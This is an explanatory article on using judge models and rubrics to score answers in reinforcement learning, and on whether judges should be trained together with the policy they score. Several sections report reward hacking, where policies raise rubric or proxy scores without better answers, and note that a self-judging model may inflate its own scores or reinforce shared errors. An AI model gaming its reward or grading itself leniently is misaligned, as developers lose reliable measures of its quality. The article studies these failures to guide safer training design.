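# Training a model's judging criteria together with its task performance

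## Judges, rubrics and rewards in model training

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions, something scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics is easy to score because a short program can compare the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for medical advice, essays or research plans, so developers usually have a second language model score them, often using a written list of criteria.

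In most training runs, that second model and its criteria stay fixed. In *joint training*, the criteria, or the model that applies them, are updated during the same run as the model they score, each using the other's outputs. This can help because criteria set at the start may miss faults that appear only once the scored model has changed. However, the scored model and the criteria may adapt to each other so that scores rise while the answers get no better.

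### The training loop

The *policy* is the model learning the task. At each step it receives a question and samples several answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. A *rollout* is one such answer, or one sequence of actions if the policy is using tools or a computer. A *judge*, which can be anything from a few lines of code to a large language model, gives each rollout a numerical score called the *reward*. An optimiser then changes the policy's weights (its numerical parameters) to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

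Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the update for a question q and an answer a as the average of Â(q, a) · ∇ log π(a | q). The first factor, the *advantage*, measures how much better the answer did than some baseline. The second is the change in weights that would make the answer more likely. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero has no effect. The judge affects the policy only through the advantage, so its written criticism has no effect on training unless it changes the score.

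Most runs also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start, because a judge's scores are less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The training objective subtracts a small multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's.

### Four kinds of judge

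An *answer checker* is a program that compares the policy's final answer with a stored solution, or runs the policy's code against tests. Its verdicts are clear and take little compute to produce. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it needs problems with known answers. It also often gives only one verdict for a long solution, without showing which step went wrong.

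A *scalar reward model* is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers commonly train it on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same question with one marked as better. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, if one answer outscores another by g, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), so a gap of 0 means even odds, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the labels. The resulting criteria are stored in the weights, where nobody can read them. Liu and colleagues report that many such models still struggle when the subject, difficulty or answer format changes.

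A *prompted language model* can judge answers without further training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the question and the answer and asks for a rating, say from 1 to 10. The model's criteria come partly from the wording of the prompt and partly from whatever standard for a good answer it learned in its original training.

The remaining kind is a *language model applying a rubric*, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require the criteria to be in plain language, explicitly related to one another, divided into independent units, and separately checkable by a judge. A typical reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7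 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer misses only the important one, the answer scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. An answer checker is a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

In the experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer in view, and GPT-4o-mini applied them. On a thousand held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, a policy trained on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Training with rubrics raised it to 35.9%, but only to 32.0% when the model wrote them without a reference answer. Much of the improvement therefore came from the reference answers, and the rubrics added a smaller gain. A generic rubric used for every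 question did worse than rubrics specific to each question. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up weights.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. It may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the optimiser needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used older algorithm, learns the baseline with an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gets the baseline from the policy's own answers. The policy answers the same question many times, 64 in that work, and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

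advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their mean is 0.6 and their deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squared deviations average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The optimiser pushes towards the first two answers and away from the other two, and it pushes three times as hard on the first and last as on the middle two. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the advantages to about ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

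If all four answers score 0.7, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all four score 0.1 or 1.0. The policy then learns nothing from the group, a problem called *advantage collapse*. A fixed rubric can produce more of these ties as the policy gets better at meeting it, which is one practical reason to change the criteria during training.

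Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 give practically the same advantages as the first example, although the judge scored the answers almost equally. If those differences are noise, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias towards questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A single correct answer in a group of eight receives an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct.

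A judge's overall severity hardly matters under GRPO, because GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's mean. If the judge scores every answer 0.2 too high, the mean rises by the same amount. But scoring only long or confident answers 0.2 too high changes what the policy learns.

### Which parts learn

In a training run, the criteria, the judge that applies them, and the policy can each be fixed or trained. Usually only the policy is trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the runs differ only in which judge they use. The data, optimiser and final evaluator stay the same across runs, and no judge changes during a run. Each is a *fixed external judge*, meaning that it is separate from the policy and its weights and criteria are frozen.

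Fixed criteria can still be elaborate. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model saw each question with seven answers ranked from best to worst and wrote three to five weighted criteria before policy training began. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) revises each rubric for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it goes five rounds unchanged. Both methods then freeze the criteria. Neither is joint training, because the policy has no part in improving the criteria and cannot affect them afterwards.

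| Arrangement | Criteria | Judge | Policy | Joint training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed external judge | fixed | fixed | learns | no |
| Rubric refined first, then frozen | fixed during the run | fixed | learns | no |
| Reward model retrained alongside the policy | inside the judge's weights | learns | learns | yes |
| Rubric generator trained, separate judge frozen | learn | fixed | learns | yes |
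| Rubric generator and judge both trained | learn | learns | learns | yes |
| One set of weights in every role | learn | learns | learns | yes |

A *rubric generator* is a model that writes the rubric for a given question. It may be a separate model, or the policy itself with a different prompt. If the judge is a scalar reward model, its criteria are contained in its weights, so the criteria and the judge can only learn together. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of this in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy.

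In the last row, unlike the others, the same weights answer the questions and grade the answers, as in self-rewarding language models. Any update to the answering can therefore change the grading too, whether or not anyone intended it. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge avoids this, because the copy is a fixed judge even though it began as the same model.

Claims about "joint training" therefore need some care, since a result for a trained rubric generator with a frozen judge may not apply to a single model that fills every role. Yang and colleagues order the arrangements by level, from people judging individual answers at the lowest to an idealised loop at the highest, in which policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. They warn that in such loops the policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stalls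 or falls. The usual protection is an *anchor*, a source of truth that training cannot change, such as known answers, human labels or a frozen set of criteria.

### Early evidence on fixed and learning judges

Training a judge alongside a policy predates the chatbots that now depend on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, and a reward predictor fitted to these choices supplied the reward. The agent practised while people compared new clips of its behaviour and the predictor kept learning from the comparisons. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.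 With 900, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function was available.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they trained the predictor only on comparisons collected at the beginning, it captured part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error cannot explain the failure, because the labels in these tests came from the game's real score. The predictor failed because the agent's later behaviour lay outside what it had learned from. Collecting feedback throughout training avoided this problem. It also tied the predictor to an outside standard, because the new labels came from people or the real score, never from the agent or the predictor.

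In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimized against a fixed reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained the policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

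The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gains and β the later losses. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, about 2.7 times as far, the formula puts the policy back at the quality it started with. Larger proxies and more data postponed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did not raise the best gold score attainable at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

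Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the judge as the policy improves. If developers retrain the reward model k times, the policy covers an equal share of the distance in each round, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score would be β · d · log k higher than after a single round over the same distance. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would yield about 2.4 times the gain. The prediction rests on these simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it.

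Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people to give the gold score. Retraining the reward model between rounds helped a great deal. Far from the starting policy, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in later rounds. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the latest. The most reliable approach also reset the policy to its starting point before each round, whereas the prediction has distance from that point accumulating steadily. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even though the reward model had improved.

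*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly from preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe the role of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. In the simplest version of their theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 37%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which covered that range, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the theory is right, labelling more pairs before training is a slow way to make a fixed judge safe to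 optimize against. The theory leaves out labels that developers gather as the policy changes, so it does not show how much a judge that keeps learning would gain.

Rubrics do not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics and either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies checked the results. The main measure was the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. This matters for the case for joint training, because a better fixed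 judge removed most of the reward hacking even though it did not learn during the run. The results also cast some doubt on the HealthBench gains of Gunjal and colleagues, whose main comparison used GPT-4o-mini both to train the policies and to grade them.

A different failure remained with the stronger judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even a judge that applies the listed criteria more faithfully cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so fixing this failure requires changing the criteria.

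## Deciding whether the judge should learn with the model

A developer can improve a judge without training it alongside the policy, by using a stronger model, rewriting the rubric, or retraining the judge after the run. Supporters of joint training therefore have to do more than show that fixed judges have faults. They argue that a fixed judge becomes less effective as the policy improves and limits what the policy can learn. They also argue that the policy is well suited to judging, because whatever improves its reasoning should improve its judging too.

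### How a fixed judge wears out

Advantages collapse as more answers meet a fixed rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds that a demanding rubric can also cause near-ties at the start of a run, when the policy fails most of its criteria. Supporters of training the judge with the model conclude that the criteria should become more demanding as the policy improves.

*RARE* (2026) measures how criteria stop distinguishing between scripts in runs that train a model to write them. It tracks the initial criteria and counts how many have given full credit to all eight scripts in a group at least once. The count rose faster later in training. This acceleration is more informative than the rise itself, because a cumulative count can never fall and a criterion may produce a tie once by luck.

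In a more direct test, they continued training from each of three checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) for 20 steps in two branches, one with the old shared rubric and one with a revised rubric. On fixed evaluation metrics, the revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. Neither rubric changed during the test, so the result supports replacing an old rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric has to be replaced continuously or that a model has to learn to do it.

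The same worry has a theoretical version. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues cites a proof that, for any finite set of fixed criteria, there is some true reward function with which those criteria have no correlation. But the proof doesn't show that this is the reward function the developer cares about, and it also applies to a rubric that changes at every step, since that rubric is still a finite set of criteria at each step.

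A fixed judge may also be given answers unlike those it was trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using answers from nine language models. They divided the models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Using three judge models and three training methods, they trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers by the same model, one correct and one incorrect. Every judge trained on the weak models' answers was less accurate on the strong models' answers. Training on the strong models' answers instead raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points.

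The main problem seems to be that strong models' answers are unfamiliar to the judge, rather than that their mistakes are harder to spot. With one exception, judges trained on strong models' answers did better on those than on weak models' answers. The problem was fairly easy to fix. The refreshed judges lost little accuracy on the older answers, and for two of the three judge models, training the old judge further worked about as well as starting again.

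These results support updating judges, but they come from different generations of models, and one policy may change less during a single run. The retraining relied on known answers, and a developer could do it between runs. Singh and colleagues also found that judges did worse on questions they had not seen. Fixing this does not require joint training either, because developers know the training questions in advance and can prepare a fixed judge for them.

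### Whether the judge limits the policy

An external judge limits how much the policy can improve. If the judge cannot tell a good answer from an excellent one, training cannot reward the difference. A larger judge raises this limit, but a company training its largest model may have no larger model to use as the judge.

Gaps in the rubric writer's knowledge can have the same effect. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to answer research questions by searching for evidence, points out that a language model writing a rubric from memory can include only what it has already learned. If the policy finds relevant facts that the rubric leaves out, it gets no credit for them. *DR Tulu* changes its rubrics during training, but it also has the rubric writer search for evidence before training starts. A developer can add that search and still keep the rubric fixed.

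The ceiling set by a fixed judge may also be higher than the argument suggests. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) give the judge's limited ability as one reason for letting a policy grade itself. But in their baseline run, they trained the open model Qwen3-32B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The policy's score on the hard subset of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.446, above the 0.32 scored by OpenAI's o3. The judge had physicians' rubrics to work from, and checking an answer against a list is easier than writing a good one, so a fixed judge can teach a policy to do things the judge could not do itself.

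Still, there must be a limit to how well a fixed judge can evaluate an improving model, and supporters of joint training have an appealing way to raise it. If the same model solves and judges, each gain in reasoning should improve both, so evaluation would keep pace with ability. *SPARK* (2025), which trains one model in both roles, describes a positive feedback loop in which more accurate rewards improve reasoning and better reasoning makes the rewards more accurate.

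### DeepSeek-V4's generative reward model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a prominent use of this idea. It is the technical report on two open-weight models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using supervised examples and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to reproduce what more than ten of these specialists had learned.

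For tasks that a program cannot easily check, DeepSeek-AI prepared training data with rubrics and replaced the usual scalar reward models with a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. The policy, which the report calls the actor, is itself the generative reward model, so reinforcement learning trains judging and answering together in the same weights.

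DeepSeek-AI claims that this brings the model's reasoning into its evaluations and results in "highly robust scoring". It also claims better performance from only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to generalise from them. However, the passage includes no ablation, so it does not compare the self-judging policy with a scalar reward model or a frozen judge. It also does not report how often the verdicts match people's or how many annotations were used. The rest of the post-training account, the evaluations, the conclusion and the appendix do not provide this information either.

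The evaluations cover tasks that are hard to verify. In DeepSeek-AI's internal comparison on functional Chinese writing, such as reports and emails, the larger model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% of the time and lost 34.1%. On 30 professional tasks, annotators who did not know which model had written what rated it as good as or better than Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. These are strong results, but the model also had a new architecture, 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data and a new way of combining specialists, so it is impossible to tell from them how much the self-judging contributed. The results do show that a major developer could use the method at very large scale and still get a strong model.

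### Whether better reasoning makes a better judge

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the link between solving and judging directly in *S2J*. They had several generative reward models try to solve a set of problems, then choose between a better and a worse answer to each one. On average, better solvers were also better judges, as the argument predicts. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all the models, so a large part of the judging errors came from not knowing the answer.

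The link was much weaker on individual problems. The models chose the wrong answer for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. These error rates are high for models that can work out the answer, since guessing would be wrong only half the time.

A model may be able to solve a problem but fail to use that ability when judging answers to it. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly. As a judge, however, it praised an answer that had halved the x-coordinate and arrived at 4, and criticised the answer that had arrived at 10.

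Sun and colleagues then trained this model to solve each problem before judging the answers. A correct verdict earned half the reward, and a correct solution of its own earned the other half. (For subjective tasks, a separate scalar reward model assessed the solution.) Training reduced the share of solvable problems that it misjudged from 37.3% to 21.1%. The runs with only one half of the reward are more revealing:

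| What training rewarded | Solvable problems misjudged | Accuracy on pairs with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Solving only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Judging only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Solving and judging | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solutions made the model a worse judge, even though it produced them as part of the judging task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judging improves automatically as reasoning improves. The combined reward worked best, so training the two abilities together can help as long as judging has its own reward. DeepSeek-AI's decision to train judging explicitly therefore looks sensible.

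Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found a similar asymmetry. They trained three small models for 1,000 steps, either to solve mathematics problems or to say whether their own solutions were correct. They then had the models check another model's solutions. Training on solving changed checking accuracy by +0.4 points for the smallest model, −4.6 for the middle one and +4.4 for the largest. Training on checking raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

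Learning to judge improved problem solving more reliably than learning to solve improved judging. Models trained only on checking solved about as many problems as models trained only on solving. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest model scored 38.4% after training on checking and 38.9% after training on solving, and its answers were about a quarter as long after training on checking. There is therefore good evidence for one half of the feedback loop in *SPARK*, that learning to judge can improve reasoning. The other half, that better reasoning improves judging, looks unreliable unless training also rewards accurate judging.

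These experiments also don't test the riskiest part of self-judging, which is using the model's own verdicts to reward its solutions. A program with access to the known answers labelled every solution as correct or incorrect. The experiments therefore show that judging was useful practice for the policy, but not that its verdicts would be safe to use as rewards.

### Shared abilities and shared errors

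Even a highly accurate judge may be a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Sharing weights can pass on the policy's abilities to the judge, but it doesn't ensure that the judge has a correct standard for a good answer. Suppose a model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, and four of its eight answers to a question give that dose while the other four give the right one. If the model also acts as the judge and gives the wrong answers a reward of 1 and the right answers 0, GRPO assigns the wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the right answers −1. Training then makes the wrong dose more likely. More careful reasoning may not help, because it starts from the same wrong figure.

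A separate judge will also get some facts wrong, but it is less likely to get the same ones wrong as the policy. It therefore matters which answers the judge gets wrong, as well as how many. Testing the judge on other models' answers can miss shared errors completely, since those answers may not contain the policy's typical mistakes. A model that judges itself may also inflate its own scores, even when its knowledge is sound.

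### Self-grading with fixed rubrics

The best evidence here for using the policy as its own judge comes from Ye and colleagues. They first checked whether ordinary training makes a model worse at grading. HealthBench includes a test of how well a model's grading matches physicians' grading, scored from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 before training and 0.675 after training against the frozen judge. Changing only the sampling temperature moved the original model's score by up to 0.003, so the safest reading is that grading ability stayed the same.

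The researchers then let the current policy do the grading. Its grading ability again did not decline, and it tended to improve as the policy's answers grew longer. With GPT-4.1 as the final grader, the self-graded policies scored 0.486 and 0.500 on the hard subset, depending on the grading temperature, while the policy with the frozen judge scored 0.446. The gains were largest in completeness and awareness of context. Communication got worse because the longer answers were less concise and harder to read.

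Self-grading also used much less compute. Each question had four answers and an average of 11 criteria, and the judge checked every criterion separately, so a batch of 32 questions required about 1,400 verdicts. Ye and colleagues report that self-grading reduced the time per step by up to 30%, though their detailed timings show reductions of 35% early in training and 25% late in training. The baseline also needed 32 extra GPUs to run the judge, which doubled its total. With those GPUs included, self-grading used 63–68% less GPU time per step. The researchers caution that the savings depend heavily on the software setup.

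The difference in tasks helps explain why grading held up here, when practice at solving had mixed effects on it in the mathematics experiments. A model judging a mathematical solution has to know or work out whether it is correct, but to apply a physician's rubric it often only has to recognise whether the answer contains a particular piece of advice. The model was also larger, and the physicians' rubrics never changed, so the policy could become more lenient in applying a criterion but could not delete one.

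The result therefore supports a limited form of self-judging, in one domain, with fixed criteria written by experts. It does not show that a policy can safely write its own criteria, and it does not clearly support the explicit judge training in *DeepSeek-V4*. When Ye and colleagues added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading to the training data, Qwen3-8B improved on the benchmark, but Qwen3-32B got worse. They suspect that the larger model could already grade well enough and that the extra objective interfered with the main one.

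### The case for a fixed judge

A fixed judge makes scores comparable over time. If the judge changes, a rising reward may mean better answers or more lenient grading. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that the two become especially hard to separate in long runs, where the rubric and the policy keep changing in turn. Changing the judge can nearly double the same model's score. When Ye and colleagues graded the original Qwen3-32B on the hard subset of HealthBench, it received 0.288 with itself as the judge, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.147 with GPT-4.1.

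If the judge becomes uniformly stricter or more lenient, GRPO's updates hardly change, but the shift in scores can mislead the developer about when to stop training and which version of the policy to keep. A simple remedy is to keep a frozen evaluator outside the training loop. *RARE* used fixed metrics for this, and Ye and colleagues used GPT-4.1. The need for comparable scores is therefore a reason to have a fixed judge in the project, but that judge need not supply the rewards.

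Independence from the policy is a stronger reason to keep the judge separate, and separation need not reduce performance. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier, froze it, and then trained a generator to improve its solutions using the verifier's feedback. The generator's first-attempt success rate rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard ones. The average after training was 31.2%, compared with 29.8% for a generator trained on its own feedback. The difference is small, so most of the improvement evidently did not depend on having a separate verifier, but freezing the verifier did no visible harm. A separate verifier also has to be good enough. Without training, verifiers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did no better than the 8-billion-parameter generator checking itself.

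A fixed judge is also simpler to audit. A developer can test it on labelled answers before the run, look for patterns in its mistakes and later recompute any reward from the same weights and rubric. If the judge changes at each of 1,000 steps, the developer has to save 1,000 versions to do the same, and a test of one version may not apply to the next. A fixed judge still needs occasional retesting, because its accuracy on early answers may not carry over to later ones.

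Finally, a training run with a fixed judge has fewer parts that can go wrong. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the largest model averaged 38.9% when trained on solving alone, 37.2% when every step mixed solving and checking, and 40.3% when phases of solving and checking alternated, so whether learning to check helped depended on the schedule. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with grading data, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 600 steps as its outputs became repetitive. It is also harder to tell whether the policy or the judge caused a failure when both are changing.

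None of this makes up for an important omission in a fixed judge's rubric. But it does mean that a developer should first try a stronger judge or a better rubric, since a stronger fixed judge removed most of the reward hacking in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

### Choosing an arrangement

Whether known answers are available should matter most, because they can keep a learning judge accurate without relying on the policy's own judgments. They also make an intermediate arrangement possible, in which the judge learns alongside the policy as a separate model. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and a reward model in the same training step, and gives the reward model a reference answer for each rollout it scores. The judge can adapt to new kinds of answers without sharing the policy's weights, but this requires running and training a second model.

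Training length matters because a longer run usually takes the policy further from where it started. The number of steps before a judge becomes unreliable varies from run to run. Two warning signs are a growing share of groups in which all the answers tie, and falling accuracy when people check the judge's verdicts on recent answers.

When the stakes are high, a separate judge and regular human checks are safer, because an error shared by the model and its judge can go unnoticed for a whole run. Self-grading is cheaper because it saves a great deal of compute. But if a high-stakes project cannot afford repeated human labelling, a shorter run against a fixed judge is a safer way to save money than self-grading. The suggestions below follow from the evidence so far, but no experiment has compared all of these arrangements on the same task.

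| Known answers? | Expected training | Stakes of undetected error | Main cost | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and a program can check them | Any length | Low or high | Collecting the answers | Answer checker, with no learned judge |
| Yes, but wording varies too much for a program | Short | Low or high | Running a second model | Fixed judge that sees the reference answer |
| Yes, but wording varies too much for a program | Long | Low or high | Running and training a second model | Separate judge that keeps learning from reference answers |
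| No | Short | Low or high | Running a strong second model | Strongest affordable fixed judge, with a rubric for each question |
| No | Long | Low | Writing good rubrics | Policy grades itself against fixed rubrics, with a frozen evaluator outside training |
| No | Long | High | Repeated human labelling | Separate judge, fixed within each round and revised between rounds using new human labels |

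## Training the criteria against known answers and human preferences

Developers can use known answers and human preferences to train the criteria as well as the policy. If the answers that meet a criterion tend to be correct, or tend to be the ones people prefer, the criterion is probably useful, and a developer can reward the model that wrote it. The criteria change during training, but they are still judged by how well they match the same known answers or human preferences.

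Training the criteria can be useful even when a program can check the answers. The program gives every correct solution the same reward, whether the reasoning was sound or lucky, and criteria for the reasoning can help distinguish these solutions. On open-ended tasks, people can compare only a limited number of answers, but a judge that has learned criteria from those comparisons can apply them to new questions.

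### How RLCER tests a criterion

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, introduced RLCER, a method that rewards a model's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes before its final answer. One model solves mathematics problems and, under a different prompt, writes the criteria for judging the solutions. A separate verifier with 4 billion parameters decides whether a solution meets each criterion, and its weights stay frozen. For each problem, a training step works like this:

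1. The model writes eight solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the known one.
2. In its role as rubric writer, the model reads each solution and writes 5 to 15 criteria for it. A merit is worth 1 to 5 points, and a flaw costs 1 to 5 points.
3. The verifier marks each criterion true or false for each of the eight solutions.
4. A criterion counts as valid only if the verdicts on it differ between solutions and have a correlation above 0.2 with correctness.
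5. Each solution earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a rubric score. The rubric score adds up the points from valid criteria and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.
6. Each rubric earns the share of its criteria that are valid, plus 1 if its format is correct.
7. The optimiser updates the shared weights using both sets of rewards.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, and the rubric writer proposes two criteria. Criterion A is "checks the result with a second method", and criterion B is "states the final answer clearly".

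| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meets criterion A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meets criterion B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the eight solutions are correct, and half meet criterion A. If the two were unrelated, about a quarter of the solutions would be correct and meet the criterion, but three of the eight (0.375) do both. The difference of 0.125 is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.5 × 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.5, so criterion A is valid. Every solution meets criterion B, so it cannot separate good solutions from bad ones. The method therefore drops it, though it may still be good advice. A rubric containing only these two criteria would receive a validity reward of 0.5.

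This encourages the rubric writer to replace criteria that the policy has mastered, because a criterion that all eight solutions meet earns no reward. The rubric also does not help on problems that the policy always solves or always fails, because correctness does not vary in those groups and so no criterion can correlate with it.

A correct solution receives a total reward between 1 and 2, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. The rubric can therefore rank correct solutions against each other, but even a perfect rubric score cannot lift a wrong solution above a correct one.

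### What RLCER gained

Sheng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. No person labelled any reasoning, but both models first learned from 40,000 examples written by a stronger model, half of them rubrics. The verifier also learned from that stronger model. The comparison run started from the same point and rewarded only correct answers.

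| Benchmark (% correct) | 4B, answers only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, answers only | 8B, RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
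| SuperGPQA science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

The first three benchmarks are mathematics competitions, and the rest test knowledge and reasoning in other subjects. RLCER did better in 11 of the 14 comparisons, but the gains are small, averaging 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the larger model's gain of 2.7 points on AIME 2024 is less than one extra problem. The larger model got worse at medicine and better at science, while the smaller model did the opposite. Each SuperGPQA subset had only 100 questions, so these changes may well be noise, and so may some of the gains.

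The comparison also limited every run to 1,500 steps instead of giving each the same compute. Writing rubrics requires extra rollouts, which Sheng and colleagues list as a drawback, so an outcome-only run with the same compute as a rubric-writing run could have trained for more steps.

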